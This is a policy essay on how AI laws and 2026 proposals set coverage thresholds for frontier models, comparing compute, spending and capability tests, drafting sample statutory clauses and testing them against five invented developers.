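Sometimes the measure itself becomes outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of operations they could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the number repeatedly. According to the institute's paper, the measure eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. A regulator with authority to change only the number could not have solved this problem.

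### Who may change the numbers

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | Delegated act, which Parliament or the member states' Council can block |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Up or down | New law, after yearly recommendations from a state department |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Regulation, with a review at least every two years |
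| Executive Order 14409 | Federal security officials | Up or down | Classified |

The EU has the most flexible public procedure. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are measures that amend non-essential parts of a law. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. The Commission could therefore respond to both kinds of drift, though the threshold is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

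California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the law's definitions need updating, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. This protects companies from sudden changes by officials, but it also means that legislators must find time for each update among all their other bills. Congress took eight years to revise the $50 billion threshold. By the estimate above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time.

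Under Executive Order 14409, officials could presumably change the classified threshold fastest of all. Outsiders would not know that they had.

### A power that only goes up

The House of Representatives bill allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. Each threshold should be the number best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must consider inflation, the cost of training, and advances in algorithms and hardware. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations.

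These instructions conflict with the limit on the Under Secretary's power. Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce dangerous models. The Under Secretary could conclude in a published review that models trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations now present catastrophic risk, and still have no power to cover them. The bill's limits on state law might also prevent states from regulating those models.

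There are still good reasons for a one-way power. A developer planning a training run two years ahead can be sure that officials will not extend the law to it. Arnold and Bernardo report that legislators worry about agencies stretching a law far beyond its purpose, for example by applying rules on extreme risks to everyday chatbots. Many people also think elected representatives should decide who must obey a law that carries penalties of up to $1 million a day. And if the number of models above 10²⁶ grows as projected, officials will need the power to raise the threshold.

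The power allows an increase over the number in the statute, so a regulator who had raised the threshold to 10²⁷ could probably repeal that regulation and return to 10²⁶. The regulator could not go below 10²⁶, however, and the required review covers only whether an increase is warranted. Companies would therefore have a regular occasion to argue for a higher threshold, with no equivalent for anyone who wants a lower one.

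On balance, an increase-only power makes sense for revenue and spending, which inflation pushes up, but not for compute. The bill's tiers already protect small companies. If officials lowered the compute threshold, a developer that had spent less than $1 billion on AI would owe only release reports and incident notices. The 2018 banking law is a useful precedent because it raised the main threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve cover banks with as little as $100 billion in assets. Congress could similarly let officials lower the compute threshold, but not below a stated minimum.

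Arnold and Bernardo suggest another safeguard, a clause stating the purpose of future updates. The clause could limit updates to covering models that are the most advanced so far in at least one field, or that substantially increase a named risk. Together with fixed review dates and advance notice, this would address most concerns about overreach while still allowing thresholds to be lowered in some cases.

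### What Congress can leave to an agency

American law limits how freely an agency can update a definition, even when Congress wants it to. Normally the agency must publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. According to the institute's paper, moving from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules usually adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for restrictions on AI chips. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute.

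Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* required judges to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency that ran it. In 2011 a court relied on it to uphold a rule that treated electric motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small", although manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to qualify. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright*, so a judge would now decide which reading of "small" was better. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who sets the threshold, every update could lead to the same kind of lawsuit.

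An explicit power to change thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's power to raise them, avoids most of this problem. But it may cover only the changes the law names. Suppose a law lets officials adjust a compute threshold, and they add a capability test because a new kind of model reaches dangerous ability with very little compute. Developers could challenge the test under the major questions doctrine, which says an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a rule on power plant emissions.

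Congress also cannot solve this by giving an agency unlimited discretion, because the nondelegation doctrine requires a statute to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing it only twice, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the majority kept the existing one. A law that named the dangerous abilities and told an agency to choose and update the tests for them would probably satisfy all three doctrines. It would be legally safer than a law that only told the agency to define "frontier model".

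### Tests that move with the frontier

Officials don't need to update a test that compares models with the current leaders. Its threshold rises as the leaders improve, so it still works as large models become more common. It also works when developers become more efficient, because it measures performance regardless of how much compute they used.

As with the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, though, a model can fall below the threshold while it is still dangerous. Suppose models can give serious help with a biological weapon once they score 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the law covers models less than a year behind the leader. At the recent pace, the threshold would rise from about 152 to 160 in roughly seven months. After that, anyone could release a new model with the same ability without taking on the law's duties. More developers would be able to build one by then,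 because the ability would be cheaper to reproduce.

Some abilities become less dangerous with time. Once software companies fix the flaws a model can find, the model is less useful to an attacker. Advice on making a pathogen stays just as dangerous unless better vaccines or detection arrive.

The institute's paper describes how frontier models could leave the category once a regulator understood their abilities and risks, rather than when a competitor released something better. American chemicals law takes a similar approach, in which a substance that is not on the list of those already made in the country counts as new and gets extra scrutiny. Arnold and Bernardo similarly suggest exempting a model that has caused no relevant harm after months of use. A clean record is weaker evidence against rare catastrophes than against common accidents, so a regulator should also want test results before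 exempting a model.

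## What a rule that names a capability level must specify

Suppose a legislature passes a law that "applies to AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities". A developer can't tell from this wording whether the law covers the model alone or the model with the tools that customers connect to it, which attacks count as dangerous, who tests for them, or what the developer may do while waiting for the result. If the legislature doesn't settle these points, an agency or a judge eventually will. The draft clauses below use a cyber rule as their example, and their numbers are only illustrations.

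### Model, system or developer

A law can attach duties to a model, to a system (a model together with its tools and other software) or to a developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for attaching duties to large developers. Its sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

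Part of their argument is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is also becoming harder to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice, and there may never be a final total for a model that keeps learning after release.

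Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might have one model that is a skilled agent but knows little about biology, and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data. Together they could be riskier than either alone, and testing each model separately would miss this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. That reason is weaker if the law already covers the developer because of its budget.

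They draw the comparison with finance themselves. Regulators supervise banks as firms because a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Frontier AI resembles banking in this respect as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers and can keep changing and monitoring it, but a model whose weights anyone can download is more like the drug.

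One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious because few firms could credibly claim to be at the frontier.

Small firms with dangerous models are a much harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread well beyond the largest companies, and admit they have no very good answer. If only a few smaller firms had such models, a separate set of rules could cover them. If many did, Ball and Ramakrishnan would put more effort into protecting infrastructure from attack. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new risks would tend to appear at those companies first.

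That last point is persuasive, but a spending threshold could become outdated quickly. If the compute needed for an ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could cost about $37 million in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. A $1 billion threshold would then miss most of the companies able to build such a model.

A law doesn't have to choose one unit for everything. Duties that concern a company's conduct, such as vetting staff and protecting training methods, can depend on its spending. Duties that concern a dangerous ability should apply to whoever has a model with that ability. For the second group, a clause that covers "frontier AI models" is weak because it ignores tools and doesn't say who must act. This is better:

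> A developer must comply if any model it has trained or substantially modified has a listed ability when combined with widely available tools.

### What the 2026 proposals would cover

Five proposals from the summer of 2026 would create a national system in the United States. Most of them start with compute and leave the capability test for later.

- Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and might add a capability threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train.
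- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also need regular outside assessments, but OpenAI does not specify the thresholds.
- Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a regulatory body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Developers would join if they had a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. That number is a placeholder until the new body or the government's standards institute, NIST, writes a capability standard. The standard would assess whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
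- ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, or started to, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a capability definition.
- Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out a plan similar to Google's, modelled on the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. It also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but adds case-by-case designation for new companies "plainly structured to evade the rules".

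Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the others, but its financial tests would exclude most of the developers that the lower threshold adds. ARI's spending threshold excludes far fewer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a single model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, so a developer that does this within a year will usually meet both of ARI's tests.

Google would let the industry-funded body write the capability standard. Thomas would give the job to the government supervisor, because membership determines who pays the costs and who votes on the rules, and existing members would gain from setting the standard in their own favour. Thomas's argument is stronger, though the industry body could still advise on which tests work.

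OpenAI's undefined thresholds are a more basic problem. Khan's (2026) commentary on OpenAI's plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that nobody can tell whether the plan protects start-ups until someone decides where the threshold is and who pays for compliance. Start-ups could have to pay for audits and evaluations to enter the frontier. Thomas is less concerned because these costs are small compared with the cost of frontier computing. Thomas also wants start-ups inside the system so that they have a say in the rules.

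Thomas's designation power would close some of the gaps left by a fixed number, but like other anti-evasion clauses, it would not cover a company that stayed below the number through good engineering. A power based on the model's abilities would cover both that company and one that deliberately evaded the number.

### The ability and the test

President Biden's 2023 executive order contained a capability definition that later laws have mostly dropped. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the definition covered large general models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or "could be easily modified" to do so. One such task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

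This list covered good concerns, but "high levels of performance" and "substantially" were too vague for a developer to check its own model against. The order therefore used a compute threshold for its reporting duties until the Commerce Department could write something more detailed. Defining a key term later can take a long time. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

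"Advanced cyber capabilities", the phrase in Executive Order 14409, has the same weakness. A draft should name something that a model either does or doesn't do:

> The listed ability is gaining control of a well-defended computer network without a person directing each step.

Each additional ability needs its own entry in the rule, because an average score could hide one alarming result. The entry for biology might rely on an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves novices' performance on biological tasks.

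The ability then needs a test. A clause that calls for "appropriate benchmarks" is weak because it leaves the testing conditions open. The law, or a regulation under it, should fix them:

> A model has this ability if it gains control of at least 30 percent of the agency's unpublished test networks, using any widely available tools and up to $10,000 of computing per network, with the model's safeguards switched off.

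The spending limit matters because a model may succeed with $10,000 of computing and fail with $100. The limit should be roughly what a serious attacker could afford, so the agency would have to revise it as computing gets cheaper.

OpenAI suggests that federal agencies judge AI systems as deployed, with their safeguards. This makes sense for a government office deciding what to buy, but a coverage trigger should depend on a test without the safeguards. The agency can run a second test with them on to see whether the developer has met its duties.

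### Who tests, and how sure they must be

A rule that says "the developer must obtain an independent evaluation" lets the developer shop for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its framework and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. ARI would have the government do all the testing at first. If enough qualified private evaluators emerged, each developer would eventually choose one and the government would assign another, with the developer's fees passing through a fund that the regulator runs.

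Khan questions whether the private evaluators are needed yet. They are useful when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier laboratories, and government testing might be quicker to set up and more independent. The main obstacle to government testing is hiring, because people who can test these models well can earn much more in industry. Thomas estimates that a strong AI engineer costs about $1 million a year.

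The developer also needs to learn the result. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never hear about them, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A better clause would be:

The agency must run the test or assign an accredited evaluator, and must give the developer the results and the reasons for its decision.

The law must also say what happens when the result is close. If it simply covers "a model that scores 30 percent or more", a lucky or unlucky run can decide the matter. A safer rule puts the uncertainty on the developer:

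> The agency must treat a model as having the ability unless the results show, with 95 percent confidence, that its true success rate is below 30 percent.

With ten test networks, a model would have to fail on all of them to be cleared, because even one success leaves too much doubt. With 30, it could succeed on up to four. These figures assume that the networks are equally hard and that success on one doesn't change the odds of success on another. The agency should fix the number of networks in advance so that nobody can keep testing until they get the result they want.

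### When testing is due, and what applies meanwhile

Testing "before release" is too late for a model that a company already uses internally. ARI's framework therefore treats internal use as deployment.

A rule must also deal with later versions of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so it is often unclear what counts as a new one. A law that required a full test after every change would be unworkable. They suggest regular disclosures instead, with an extra one whenever a major decision is likely to bring a large gain in ability. Similarly, Anthropic's rule for publishing test results applies when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a dangerous field, or has weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

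A testing clause can combine these ideas, using a short automated screening test to detect large changes:

> A developer must submit a model for testing before using it outside the testing team, before releasing it, every six months after that, and after any change that substantially improves its result on the agency's screening test.

The agency will sometimes miss its deadline for evaluating a model, and OpenAI's plan would then let the developer release the model without penalty. Suppose the agency can finish two evaluations a month and six models arrive at once, each with a 30-day deadline. Four of them could be released without an evaluation. Khan observes that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension as one alternative.

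Developers have a reasonable complaint too, because an agency without a deadline could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. The law can protect them by treating releases that a developer can reverse differently from those it can't:

> Until the agency decides, the developer must secure the model against theft and limit access to testers and approved partners. The agency has 30 days to decide and may extend this once, by 30 days, if it gives written reasons. After that, the developer may offer the model through its own service but may not publish the weights.

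If the agency later found a dangerous ability, the developer could still withdraw the service. This compromise would be harder on open-weight developers, who may have no service to withdraw. They would need some way to force a decision, such as a court order with a short deadline.

### How coverage ends

Duties shouldn't last only "while the model is at the frontier", because a competitor's progress would then end them. A better clause ties the end of coverage to the danger:

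> Duties end when a new test rules out the ability, or when the agency finds that the ability no longer gives attackers a substantial advantage. They do not end merely because other models have become more capable.

The developer should be able to ask for such a finding at any time, with new evidence.

ARI would also end the whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law that may no longer fit the technology. But it could also remove the rules at a dangerous moment if Congress failed to agree. Regular reviews would avoid that risk if the law stayed in force until Congress changed it.

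### Five invented developers

Suppose that the heavy duties are meant for developers whose models can give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

- **A leading laboratory** spends $20 billion a year. Its best model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and can break into well-defended networks.
- **A start-up** spends $150 million a year. It distilled its model from a larger one using 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The model scores 158 and is nearly as good at cyberattacks.
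- **A heavy spender** puts $3 billion a year into AI, but its model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, scores only 148 and has no dangerous ability.
- **A foreign open-weight developer** spends $600 million a year, including $250 million on training. Its model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, scores 159 and has the dangerous cyber ability. Anyone can download it.
- **A biology company** spends $30 million a year. It trained a model on genetic sequences with 2 × 10²³ operations. The model can help experts design more dangerous viruses but can't hold a conversation, so it has no score on the general index.

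The "compute alone" trigger covers models above 10²⁶ operations. The "compute plus spending" trigger also requires spending above $1 billion a year. The threshold for the capability score is 155 on the general index.

The last trigger starts with a low threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The 10²³ figure comes from Biden's order. Any model above its threshold must undergo tests for each listed ability, and the heavy duties apply unless the tests rule those abilities out. Officials can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can contest the result.

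| Developer | Should the heavy duties apply? | Compute alone | Compute plus spending | Capability score | Presumption, then testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Yes | **Missed** | **Missed** | Covered | Covered |
| Heavy spender | No | **Covered** | **Covered** | Not covered | Tested, then cleared |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Yes | Covered on paper | **Missed** | Covered on paper | Covered on paper |
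| Biology company | Yes | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** | Covered |

Bold marks the errors. A compute threshold alone misses the start-up, which used distillation to reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations, and covers the heavy spender, which used a lot of compute badly. Adding a spending test fixes neither error and creates a new one by excluding the foreign developer, which spends too little to meet it. An added requirement can only remove developers from coverage, so it can't bring in those whose dangerous models fall below the compute threshold.

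Covering a company that spent heavily on a harmless model is less of a mistake if the duties concern the company's conduct, because its training methods may be worth stealing and its next model may be much more capable. It would be a serious mistake if the duties included months of restrictions on the harmless model.

The capability score classifies the general models well but misses the biology model. It also catches the start-up's model less reliably than the table suggests. With a standard error of 3 points, a model whose true score is 158 would score below 155 about 16 percent of the time. Nobody knows whether 155 is the right threshold, either.

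Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI rules with academics, companies and civil society groups, left open how rules should treat specialised models. Existing laws mostly do not address the question. The EU's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models, and California's definition requires training on broad data, so the biology company would fall outside both even if it used a thousand times more compute.

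Toner and Fist also describe two ways to build a trigger. A law can start with a narrow definition and add other models, or start with a broad one and let companies exempt themselves. The presumption followed by testing combines elements of both. It uses compute only to decide which models to examine. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives compute a similar role, as a useful early screen that can't govern what happens after training.

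This trigger gets all five cases right partly because the cases suit it. It would miss a biology model trained with 5 × 10²² operations unless someone alerted the officials. It would clear the start-up if the testers did a poor job. It would also send many harmless models for testing, probably hundreds by 2030 if Epoch AI's projection is right. The agency would have to clear the obviously harmless ones with a quick screening test, or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

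The 2026 proposals differ on the same cases. Anthropic's criteria would cover only the leading laboratory and the heavy spender. The starting criteria of Google, ARI and Thomas would add the foreign developer, at least on paper. None of these criteria would cover the start-up or the biology company, although the later capability tests might. OpenAI's plan cannot be applied to any of the cases until someone sets its thresholds.

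American officials may be unable to make the foreign developer comply, and its model's weights are already public. Thomas would put the duties on companies that offer such models in the United States. Officials would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed the tests. Businesses could deploy only those models and would have to declare that they had not weakened a model's safeguards or made it more dangerous. This could work for cloud companies and large firms, but not for a determined person who runs the model privately.

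### Where the comparison with finance fails

Banks report the same figures under the same detailed instructions, but AI developers have no standard way to measure capability. Regulators can't copy the Basel buckets, in which 100 more points means a slightly higher surcharge, because nobody knows what 100 more points of capability would mean. They can still publish the conditions of a test and explain their decisions. They can also set a floor under developers' own estimates, as bank regulators do for banks' estimates of risk. Such a floor is more useful when firms measure themselves in different ways.

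The Basel score estimates the damage a bank's failure would cause, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is financially healthy, if a customer misuses it or a thief runs a copy. A model stolen from a company with 20 employees is as useful to the thief as the same model stolen from a large one. A developer's size is therefore a poor guide to this danger, and extra capital would do little except help pay for the damage.

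Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a different risk, for which size matters more. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one AI system, an attack on it could disrupt the whole economy, much as the failure of a large bank could. The number of users is a sensible measure of this risk. For both risks, the Basel practice of leaving good management out of the trigger still makes sense.

Financial regulators can also correct many of their mistakes. If FSOC was wrong to release Prudential, it can designate the company again. But an agency that wrongly clears an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. This makes a rebuttable presumption more valuable for AI than for finance, but only if it applies before the weights are public. Afterwards, the activities-based approach is more useful, through rules for the companies that host open-weight models or for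 the laboratories that make synthetic DNA.

The last difference is that a bank's business rarely changes completely within a year, so a yearly list works for banks, but a leading AI model may have a successor within three months. Annual reviews and long inquiries still suit developers, whose spending and security practices change more slowly. For models, the best parts of financial regulation to borrow are those that don't require a new designation each time, such as FSOC's rule that a designation passes to a successor.
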